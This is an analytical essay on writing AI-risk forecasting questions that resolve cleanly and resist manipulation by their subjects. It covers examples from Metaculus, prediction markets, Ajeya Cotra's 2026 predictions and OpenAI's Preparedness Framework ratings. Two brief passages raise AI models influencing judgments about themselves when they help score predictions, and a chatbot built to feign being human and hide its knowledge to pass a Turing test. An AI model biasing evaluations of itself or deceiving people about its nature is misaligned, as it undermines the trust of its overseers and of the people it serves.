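# Writing forecasting questions about AI risk that resolve cleanly and withstand influence by their subjects

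## What a forecasting question consists of and how it can go wrong

A forecasting question asks about a future event in a form that lets people assign it a probability now and check the answer later. "Will AI turn out to be dangerous?" is too vague to qualify. "Will a regulator in the European Union fine an AI developer more than €100 million before 1 January 2029?" nearly qualifies, but it leaves some details unclear, such as whether a fine counts if a court later cancels it. People who disagree about the risks of AI use such questions to replace an argument about attitudes with probabilities that they can compare and later score.

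Most public questions appear on a few platforms. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and publishes their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Manifold started with play money.

Forecasting questions about AI risk fail in two main ways, usually because of how they are worded. People may be unable to agree afterwards on what the answer was, or the people, companies or AI systems that the question is about may be able to change the answer, the measurement behind it or the market price.

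### The parts of a question

A question about whether AI developers will lose control of their systems needs an event that an outsider could recognise, such as a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer its developer does not control, without anyone having told it to. It also needs a deadline, which might be "before 1 January 2029, UTC". The *resolution criteria* are the written rules that determine which outcome counts as which answer, and by when. Here they would have to cover a copy made during a safety test, and a model that had copied half its weights when an engineer stopped it. The *resolution source* is the document, dataset, body or person used to settle the question, perhaps the developer's own incident reports. The *resolver* applies the criteria and declares the answer. A *fallback rule* determines how to resolve the question if the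 named source or test disappears or changes, for example if the developer stops publishing incident reports in 2027.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* shows how to add these parts to a vague question. The question of whether the US Congress will do a good job is too vague to resolve. Asking whether its approval rating will exceed 40% on 1 December 2026 is better, but pollsters report different figures. The final version specifies the first update to the *New York Times* approval tracker after that date.

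That last detail can matter more than it seems to. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) compares two markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures, so traders who think they are betting on the same thing hold different contracts.

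Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria were met. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on the test. A clairvoyant could watch every output of every system for the next decade and still be unable to answer, because nobody has defined "goal" or explained how to tell a supplied goal from any other. The guidelines suggest asking several narrower questions that together address the theme.

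Platforms differ in who resolves questions. On Metaculus, only staff can resolve a question, though they hand the decision on a few high-impact ones to a named person or group called a Resolution Council. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally decides. On many Polymarket contracts, a proposer puts up a bond and submits an answer, which others have a limited time to challenge. An outside voting system called UMA settles disputed answers.

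The resolver can also *annul* a question, which means cancelling it without an answer so that nobody receives a score. Metaculus labels such a question "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them or rested on an assumption that proved false.

### Scores and prices

Once a question resolves, the platform scores the forecasts. A common formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

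The squaring has a purpose. Take a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. With a belief of 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports it honestly and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true probability. The derivation treats *p* as fixed, so if the report itself changes the chance of the event, honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to give the best expected score.

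Brier scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. Their forecasts differed by a factor of ten, but almost any other question they answer will affect their overall scores more than this one. Telling good forecasters of rare events from bad ones therefore takes a great many questions, and losing some to bad wording makes it harder.

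Prediction markets use money instead of a score. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects an average payout of 40 cents from a contract that costs 25 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. This is the reasoning behind Polymarket's statement that a price of $0.25 means a 25% chance. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) responds to the economist Charles Manski, who had argued that little theory supported this interpretation. The paper shows that in a broad class of models, the price is usually close to the traders' average belief. The size of the gap depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary.

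The probability a market displays also depends on a convention. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. With a buyer at $0.34 and a seller at $0.40, it shows 37%, even if nobody has traded at that price. When the gap exceeds ten cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead, so in a market with few participants the published probability may reflect one person's purchase from some time ago.

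### Six faults

In 2019 a project that built a database of questions about AI progress published *Best practices for question writing*, which lists six ways such questions go wrong.

*Ambiguity* comes from terms with many meanings, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). One forecaster may picture a program that passes a set of exams and another a program that could run a company, so their probabilities are for different events. *Underspecification* occurs when the rules leave out a possible outcome, which can happen even when every word is clear. For example, a question might resolve yes if a journal article finds commercial speech recognition more accurate than human listeners. If an article then reports that the software is more accurate on some kinds of recording and less accurate on most others, the criteria don't determine how the question should resolve.

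A *spurious resolution* is an outcome that meets the letter of the criteria even though the event the author wanted to track did not happen. The project's example asks whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. If the United States took over Ford to keep car factories running, and Ford owned a self-driving research division, the question would resolve yes.

The next two faults are harder to spot because the question still resolves cleanly. With a *trivial pathway*, something irrelevant to the question's purpose decides the answer. One example is a question about when a program will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. Few people were entering the yearly competition, so the date depended mostly on whether anyone with money and skill chose to try, and less on progress in reasoning about physics, which the question seems to concern. *Failed parameter tuning*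 means choosing a threshold that leaves no uncertainty to forecast. For example, a forecast that the world will invest less than $100 trillion in AI research in a given year would be correct but uninformative.

The last fault is *bad incentives*, where the best-scoring answer differs from the honest one. An example is the question of whether the world will end in 2024, because forecasters can be scored only if it doesn't. If the world survives, a forecaster who believes in a 10% chance and reports it receives a Brier score of 0.01, while a colleague who reports zero receives a perfect 0. Although the Brier score is a proper scoring rule in general, it rewards understatement here. This matters for questions about AI risk because extinction is the outcome that many people worried about AI most want forecast honestly.

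Metaculus describes a related problem, in which a question can clearly resolve one way but not the other. "Did any AI developer conceal a serious incident in 2026?" could resolve yes the day after a leak, but no document could ever establish that the answer is no. If the question can realistically only resolve yes or be annulled, a forecaster who cares about her score should predict close to 100%, whatever she believes about the developers. Having the question resolve no if nothing leaks by a set deadline would fix this.

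### What unclear criteria do to a forecast

One might hope that a little vagueness only adds noise. It does something worse, which a short calculation brings out. Let the event have a 30% chance. Suppose that in 20% of cases the outcome is unclear under the criteria, and that the resolver then says yes half the time. The right forecast for the question is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.24 + 0.10 = 34%.

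Ten of those 34 points come from predicting how the resolver will rule on unclear cases. If forecasters expect the resolver to say yes in nine unclear cases out of ten, the correct forecast rises to 42%, and if they expect yes in only one out of ten, it falls to 26%, even though nothing about AI has changed. A reader who sees only the 34% cannot recover the 30% from it, because many combinations of event, vagueness and resolver give the same total.

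The distortion grows as the event gets rarer. If an event has a 2% chance, only 5% of cases are unclear, and the resolver still rules "yes" on half of those, the right forecast is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 4.4%. More than half of that figure comes from the resolver's rulings on unclear cases. Annulling every unclear case would remove the distortion, but for questions about accidents or loss of control, it would probably also discard near misses, which a reader would particularly want to know about.

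When a question is ambiguous, traders have to predict how it will be resolved as well as what will happen. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a Manifold question on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022. It argues that anyone with serious money at stake would have researched the question author's earlier sympathies towards Russia and Ukraine. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a market about US action in Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E aircraft did not meet the criteria. Those traders lost, and a standard test of trading skill then classed them as unskilled, though they had responded sensibly to public information about an unclear rule.

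Two resolvers can disagree even about an event that millions of people watched. People traded about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl, according to *It's Not on the House*, an account by the law firm Steptoe. She danced and mouthed lyrics in the background, without a microphone. Polymarket resolved the question as yes. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but the company found it unclear whether she had sung, so it settled the market at the last traded price, 26 cents for yes and 74 for no. To predict how the question would resolve, a forecaster would have needed to know the platform as well as what would happen in the show.

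AI questions have the same problem with their measurements. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of language models as traders, excluded a market that depended on a ranking of AI models. Public leaderboards can rank models differently on a given day, so the operator's choice of leaderboard would have decided the result. The paper predicts that such problems will fade as markets mature. That seems optimistic for AI, where the benchmarks keep changing.

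### The letter and the intent

Some cases will stay unclear however carefully someone writes the question. Platforms then either annul the question or let an arbiter decide, as Juan Gil notes in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. Forecasters disagree about which principle the arbiter should use.

One school holds that a question should resolve according to its exact wording, because forecasters have no other way to know what the writer meant. Metaculus calls resolution criteria "akin to a legal contract" and defends the comparison as a matter of fairness. If two people read the criteria diligently and reach different, reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of her own. The pooled forecast is also worse, because it averages answers to two different questions.

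Following the exact wording of the rules can also produce the wrong resolution. Gil recounts a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It launched one in time, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment because it considered the details a national security matter, and the market resolved no. A question about an AI incident could fail in the same way if it relies on confirmation from the company or an intelligence agency. More detailed rules don't always help. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes a Kalshi contract on student debt forgiveness with long and precise rules, one of which required a law or an executive order. The government announced relief by another route, and traders who had followed the news correctly lost money. Each condition an author adds is another way for the criteria to diverge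 from the headline.

In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim argues for resolving questions by their intent. He compares them to accounting standards, which rely on detailed rules in America and on general principles internationally. Rules are predictable and work even when nobody trusts the accountant, but each new financial instrument opens new loopholes. Principles can adapt, provided that someone trustworthy applies them. Manheim observes that forecasters want clear rules, but the people who read the forecast want to know about the world, and a forecast that serves only the forecasters has missed its purpose. A question about COVID-19 cases in early 2020, for example, could end up measuring how fast governments rolled out tests. If a question's named source shuts down, leaves an old figure on its page and directs visitors to a successor, Manheim would use the successor's figure,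 even though a literal reading calls for the old one.

Although Metaculus describes its questions as contracts, it does roughly what Manheim wants in that last case. Its staff try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent unless the question forbids it. Manheim, in the discussion under his post, concedes that intent should govern when the wording is ambiguous but should not change the result when the wording is clear. The two positions are therefore much closer than they sound, but they still differ over who decides whether the wording is clear. One of Manheim's readers objected that wording which he and its author found unambiguous had confused another forecaster.

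Real-money prediction markets give some support to that worry. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a community handbook, tells traders that the "spirit of the market" counts. For example, if the question is whether someone ate a sandwich, a hot dog does not qualify, even if it fits a dictionary definition. The handbook also describes as inconsistent the rulings in two markets, one on a motor race and one on a mayoral primary. Both markets allowed the resolver to rely on a consensus of credible reporting, but voters refused to do so for the race and accepted it for the primary. The error was a failure to apply a written clause, so it is little evidence for resolving by the letter either, since people with discretion will use it unevenly whichever approach they follow.

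A question about AI risk may run for years while the technology changes, so relying only on its literal wording probably requires too much foresight from the author. The sensible course is to state the intent in the question and say when it applies. An author can write that the figure from the named source stands whatever happens, or that the source is only a guide and a named resolver may depart from it for stated reasons. Either choice reduces how much forecasters have to predict about the resolver.

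### How the subject can influence the question

Even when a question has clear criteria, it can still be influenced by its *subject*, the person, company, group or AI system whose conduct or opinion it is about. In the example of the self-copying model, the developer is the subject and also publishes the resolution source. Metaculus asks question authors to imagine stakes high enough to tempt someone to interfere, and to avoid questions where the interference would be illegal or harmful. *Subject influence* is any effect, whether or not it involves crime or fraud, that the subject has on the outcome, the measure, the price or the resolver because the question exists or because its forecast is known. It works through four channels.

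- *Acting on the outcome*: the subject does, or refrains from doing, the thing in question because of the question or a bet on it.
- *Changing the measure*: the subject alters the test, scale, definition or report that settles the question, while the facts underneath stay the same.
- *Moving the price*: the subject trades, or gets others to trade, so that the market shows a convenient probability, a use of large positions to create narratives that K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) lists among the hazards of these markets.
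- *Reacting to the published forecast*: the subject sees the probability and behaves differently because of it, which makes the forecast *performative*, meaning that its publication changes the chance of the event.

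## A question that outlived its tests: Metaculus on "weakly general" AI

In January 2020 a Metaculus user named Anthony posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. By "weakly general" he meant a single program that can do several unrelated things that a typical college-educated person finds easy. About 1,800 people have forecast the date. The question was still open in autumn 2026, although one of its criteria is a school exam and AI models had by then proved results that mathematicians had not. It has probably stayed open more because of the tests chosen than because AI systems lack the ability.

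### Four tests for one system

The wording, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, requires one system to do four things.

- *Pass a Turing test*, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The system must do this reliably, in a test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots.
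- *Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas*, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret. In "The coat would not fit in the bag because it was too small", the reader has to work out that "it" means the bag.
- *Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT*, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The exam must date from about 2015 to 2020, and the system's training data may include fewer than ten SAT papers.
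- *Learn Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play, using only the picture on the screen and the normal controls.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it must be able to explain its answer to an exam problem or describe its progress in the game. Anthony wanted to exclude a set of four specialist programs behind one menu, which a research team might have built in 2020.

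The question can resolve through a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system would pass. If people dispute a claim, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Accepting a developer's statement makes the subject of the question a resolution source as well. A company could issue the statement to get credit for the first general AI, or keep quiet about an equally capable model because it was worried about regulators.

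The rule for the date also leaves a gap. The question resolves to the day on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. If a university runs the missing Turing test in 2028 on a model released in 2026, the question could resolve to either year, depending on whether the release announcement counts as describing an ability that nobody had yet tested.

### Where the question stands

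The median forecast at first moved earlier quickly. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it went from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then within about a year to January 2026. The median on Metaculus later moved to later dates. It was April 2027 in August 2025, October 2027 two months later, and June 2028 by June 2026. In July 2026 it moved earlier again, to 3 September 2027, with a 50% chance that the date would fall between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

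From August 2025 to June 2026, the median stayed between 20 and 24 months away while the models kept improving. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, the expected wait never gets shorter, and the median date moves a month later for each month that passes without it. Forecasters would produce roughly this pattern if they were waiting for somebody to decide to run a test. The pattern would also fit forecasters who had become more doubtful about AI, so the medians alone can't show which explanation is right.

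Metaculus administrators ruled that the first criterion requires an adversarial test with judges who know the subject reasonably well, because transcripts of past Loebner contests showed judges testing the chatbots with Winograd schemas. The ruling made the first criterion, already the hardest of the four, harder to meet. Metaculus has not accepted any system as meeting all four.

### How the tests aged

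The Loebner Prize's organisers held it for the last time in 2019, in a format without judges, before most of the forecasters arrived. Anthony's wording still works, but only just, because it asks for a test "of the type" that would win silver, which allows a substitute. The substitute has to resemble the original, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post by a forum user called hold_my_fish, reconstructs how demanding the original was. In each of four rounds, four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning one machine and one person. To win silver, a machine had to fool half of the judges.

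According to the post, even a perfect imitator would sometimes lose by chance. If the machine is indistinguishable from a person, each judge has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, and the probability that at least two of four judges do so is 11/16, or 69%. The word "reliably" in the criterion might mean winning several times, and a perfect imitator would win three contests in a row only about 32% of the time.

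Passing the Turing test also requires skills that developers have little reason to teach. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a machine reveals itself if it knows the exact population of Norway, because most people would say they had no idea. A judge could also identify most commercial chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because they would respond with a polite lecture. A developer would have to build a version that hides its knowledge, drops its usual refusals and claims to be human, so meeting the Turing test criterion depends partly on company policy.

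Two related Metaculus questions fared no better. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened after the contest had ended. Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031 and put only 0.5% on a date after 2100, which seems far too little for a prize that no longer existed. It resolved as ambiguous in March 2025, though the facts were fairly clear by then and "annulled" would arguably have been the better label under the site's own definitions. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters and a forecast of 60%. In December 2024 it had closed but had not been resolved.

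The SAT criterion aged differently. Fixing the exam to 2015–2020 protects the question against later changes to the SAT, but it also guarantees that the papers will have circulated for years before a new model is tested on them. The limit of ten papers in the training data was meant to deal with this. Developers train on huge collections of web text and rarely disclose the contents, so outsiders cannot check the limit, and a developer would have to filter out old exams deliberately to meet it. A model could far exceed the required mathematical ability and still fail because of this clause.

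For the Winograd schema test, the question accepts any comparable dataset on which people score above 90%, which protects against the loss of a particular dataset. This fallback offers less protection against memorisation, because a fixed set of published sentences can end up in training data, just as an exam can.

People who test AI on games have taken up games other than Montezuma's Revenge. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, and in June the company's model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Neither result settles the Atari criterion, because Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps, while Pokémon waits for the player to choose a move.

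Even "unified system" has become harder to apply. Most AI agents now consist of a model and a *harness*, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the test organisers' standard harness, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning between requests. Anthony's question has no rule for which of these would count as the system's own score.

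### The least popular test sets the date

A question that requires passing four tests resolves when the last one is passed, so its probability can't exceed that of the least likely test. Suppose three of the tests each have a 95% chance of being passed in public within a year, the fourth has a 20% chance, and the four are independent. The chance of all four is then 0.95³ × 0.20, or about 17%. If progress in AI made the first three certain, the forecast would rise only to 20%, but if someone offered to pay for the fourth test and its chance doubled, the forecast would double.

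The test that keeps the question from resolving may not be the one AI finds hardest. Each test needs a developer or researcher who wants the result enough to run the test and publish it, and they have as little reason to run a test that models obviously pass as one that has gone out of fashion. The Angry Birds question could also resolve for this kind of trivial reason. AGI Society, which runs a research conference on general AI, made its comparison after the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived. For GPT-6 Astra, it highlights results in research-level mathematics, office work, programming and operating a computer. For the Turing test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

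Requiring the same system to pass every test makes this worse, because developers replace their models every few months. A Turing test on one model and an Atari run on its successor would not resolve the question. The developers' statement could resolve it instead, if a company chooses to make one.

A commenter on the Loebner post argued that AI capable of automating research on AI software would matter more than passing the contest, and could also pass it. Such AI may be able to pass, but the question still might not resolve, because automated researchers might have no more interest in the Loebner format than human researchers do.

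Traders on Manifold had the same difficulty. Victor Li's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* borrowed the Metaculus question, and commenters read the criteria differently. One trader thought that only the Turing test and unification remained. Another replied that no system had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required standard, and a third doubted that any developer would keep SAT questions out of a training run to satisfy Metaculus. When asked what would happen if nobody attempted the Loebner test, Li said he would resolve the market yes if he and a majority of industry experts considered the system weak AGI. This replaced a missing test with an undefined poll. Li also said he was betting on no, because he expected the experts not to recognise the system as weak AGI, so he had play money on a market he would resolve himself.

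This weakness also affects other forecasts, such as Metaculus's question about how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median answer from 357 forecasters was 28.1. If the weak AGI date is late because nobody ran a chatbot contest, the interval will look shorter than it was, and readers may take it as evidence of a sudden leap in ability.

A better fallback rule would have covered a test that nobody runs as well as one that disappears. For the Turing test, it could have accepted any published trial in which 100 judges who know how chatbots behave each question a machine and a person for 25 minutes, and at least 40 pick the wrong one. A machine indistinguishable from a person would pass such a trial 98% of the time, and one that fools only a quarter of judges would almost never pass. The rule would also need a time limit, such as two years after a system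 meets the other three criteria. If nobody had published a suitable trial by then, Metaculus might pay for one, let a named panel decide, or drop the criterion. Dropping it is cheapest but changes what the question measures, so forecasters would have to know from the start that this could happen. The existing panel, which votes on whether a system meets the criteria, can't do this job for long because it depends on the author, and the question is due to close in 2200.

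### An exam that takes place anyway

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, included a question that held up much better. It was about an AI system reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records as gold-medal standard.

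The Olympiad would have taken place without any interest from computer scientists. Its organisers write new problems each year, so a model cannot have memorised the answers if it sits the paper before solutions circulate. Marking follows an established procedure. The contest is also prestigious enough that AI developers wanted to be seen doing well at it. The Loebner Prize existed only to test chatbots, and when interest in it faded, there was nobody else to keep it going.

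The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The tournament had many questions with early deadlines, so its organisers could check the forecasters while the answers were still useful. The 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The two groups did about equally well, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both also underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the 1,800 people who forecast weakly general AI, because their question has not resolved.

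The Olympiad question still needed careful wording. Software cannot enter the contest or win a medal, so a strict resolver could have refused to count 35 points as gold. A sound rule would have accepted a score at or above that year's gold threshold, achieved on that year's problems within the contestants' time limit and graded by qualified markers. It would also have said what to do if the organisers cancelled a contest, most simply by using the next one held before the deadline.

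### A paper that could be published

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She scored them early, as of 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). The predictions came in pairs, covering games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each pair she gave one task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%.

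AI systems had clearly completed two of the easier tasks. They had finished Pokémon games, and several had scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, which required solving its hardest problem. They had probably completed a third task, making a simple visual novel. They had not completed five others, including organising a wedding for 100 guests. She called the prediction about a child's birthday party unclear.

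That left the harder mathematics prediction, to which she had given 20%: that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof checkers. Cotra at first counted the prediction as met. When she said so online, several people objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. She concluded that the wording was ambiguous in this case, but that AI had met the prediction in spirit, since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. She also acknowledged that the agents' poor writing might prevent them from meeting the literal version by the end of the year.

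The task in this case combined two abilities, finding a result and explaining it, and the difficulty arose without any test disappearing. The two usually go together in human mathematicians, but AI had acquired one much faster than the other. Cotra could have stated which ability mattered, for instance by allowing a person to rewrite the text but not to supply any step of the argument. "Could get published" also needed a rule. An actual acceptance is easy to verify, but review can take longer than the time left before the deadline, and a journal might reject a paper because an AI wrote it. If no decision had arrived by 31 December, a fallback might be to ask three editors in the field, named in the question, whether they would have sent the result out for review and expected it to pass.

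Cotra had a lot of help with the scoring from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable judged that an AI had probably organised a birthday party without anybody documenting it, while Sol judged that this probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Fable first judged the four-minute video task done, but Cotra took the good precaution of asking the models for specific examples, and they found only simpler scenes. Because the predictions were about models of this kind, using them in the scoring could let the subjects influence the result, though nothing in her account suggests that either model was trying to make itself look better.

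She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but cautioned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. The same bias can affect anyone who writes questions to resolve cleanly. If they leave out every task that is hard to define, AI will do unusually well on the tasks that remain, and forecasts based on those tasks may exaggerate what it can do elsewhere.

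## When the company owns the scale: OpenAI's risk ratings in a 2025 survey

A year before making her predictions for 2026, Ajeya Cotra took part in a survey about what AI would do in 2025. The website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people responded. Four of the eleven questions were about whether OpenAI would report higher risk ratings for its models by the end of 2025. OpenAI had written the rating scale, ran the tests and announced the results. In April 2025 it replaced the scale, so the organisers had to decide how to interpret their questions about the old one.

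Most respondents followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with the organisers, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

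### Four questions on one company's scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets out four kinds of risk to track, each rated Low, Medium, High or Critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. On the CBRN scale, a Medium model helps experts create a known threat. A High model enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create any CBRN threat. For persuasion, Medium means content about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and High means matching a "country-wide change agent", which would be hard to test.

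OpenAI gave each model one rating without its safeguards and another with them. The survey used the first, which the company called the "pre-mitigation" score. The CBRN question was whether, as of 31 December 2025, OpenAI would have reported a system with a pre-mitigation score of High or above. The other three questions had the same form.

| Category | Starting level | Level asked about | Median forecast | Final resolution |
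|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes, after an earlier ruling that it could not resolve |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Annulled |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |

Published accounts disagree about two of the starting levels. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers' progress report (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), lists OpenAI's o1-preview model as Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. Epoch AI lists it as Medium on CBRN and Low on cybersecurity. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, its February 2025 report on its tests of that model, records the first Medium cybersecurity rating for any model, so o1-preview must have been Low. The CBRN question asked about High, which is one step up only if the starting level was Medium. The organisers seem to have swapped the two ratings.

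The slip did little harm because each question specified the required level. The heading above the four questions was only about whether scores would exceed those of o1-preview. If that had been the whole question, anyone using the wrong starting level would have forecast a different event.

### OpenAI replaces the scale

Two of the questions resolved before OpenAI changed anything. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the survey closed, OpenAI (2025) announced that its o3-mini model was the first to reach Medium on autonomy. In February it rated deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, Medium on cybersecurity. Deep research had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges when it could browse and 47% when it could not. Some of the difference came from finding published solutions online, so OpenAI had to judge how much of the higher score reflected skill.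 Both scores were above its threshold for Medium, but in a closer case that judgement would have decided the rating.

On 15 April OpenAI published a second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It removed the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its safety work. The company kept biological and chemical risks as a tracked category but moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. It split autonomy into self-improvement, which it still tracks, and two other abilities, which it only researches. It removed persuasion from the framework.

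OpenAI said it removed persuasion because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was not all of the company's safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of persuasion the big change he was "definitely not okay with". Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was glad to see an update but thought the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models.

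The change affected the forecasters as if OpenAI had altered the measure to avoid a bad answer. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had the survey in mind, so this was not subject influence in the strict sense. The forecasters also had some warning, because in 2023 OpenAI had called the framework a "living document", described its risk thresholds as speculative and said it intended to update the section containing them frequently.

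In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues resolved the cybersecurity and autonomy questions as yes and announced that the other two would resolve as ambiguous. By the time Epoch AI wrote up the results, the CBRN question had also become a yes, leaving only persuasion without an answer.

### What a discarded scale leaves behind

If the disputed questions are taken literally, the answer to both was no. They asked whether OpenAI would report a certain score, and in April it stopped issuing such scores without having reported that one. The organisers were right not to use this reading, because a no would have implied that OpenAI had looked for a High level of risk and had not found it.

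Counting a High rating under the new framework towards the old CBRN question is also reasonable. In version 2, a model is High if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, which is very close to the 2023 wording about people with basic training. However, a model could have been High on the old scale and below High on the new one, because the 2023 definition also covered nuclear threats and models that help an expert develop a novel threat. Version 2 moved nuclear threats to the research list and dropped novel threats from the High level, keeping only highly dangerous ones, which had been Critical since 2023.

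The new ratings could therefore support a yes but not establish a no. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that neither model had reached High in any category, but this did not show where they would have stood on the old CBRN scale. If the organisers were prepared to revive the question only for a High rating, it could only resolve yes or go unresolved, the same fault as in a question about whether a company has concealed an incident.

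The wording also left open whether the question was about a rating or an ability. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* of 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated a model as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. A question about ratings could reasonably resolve yes based on that announcement, but a question about what models can do should not. Epoch AI focuses on ability in its explanation, where it quotes the 2023 definition and concludes that a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met it.

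The CBRN ruling makes a large difference to how good the forecasts look. On the cybersecurity and autonomy questions alone, someone who had submitted the median forecasts would have an average Brier score of

(0.40² + 0.35²) / 2 = 0.14.

Counting the CBRN question as a yes adds a score of 0.70² = 0.49 and raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time. If the organisers had resolved the question as no, the average would have been 0.12. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill, and here one disputed ruling could move the median forecaster from a good score to one worse than always answering 50%.

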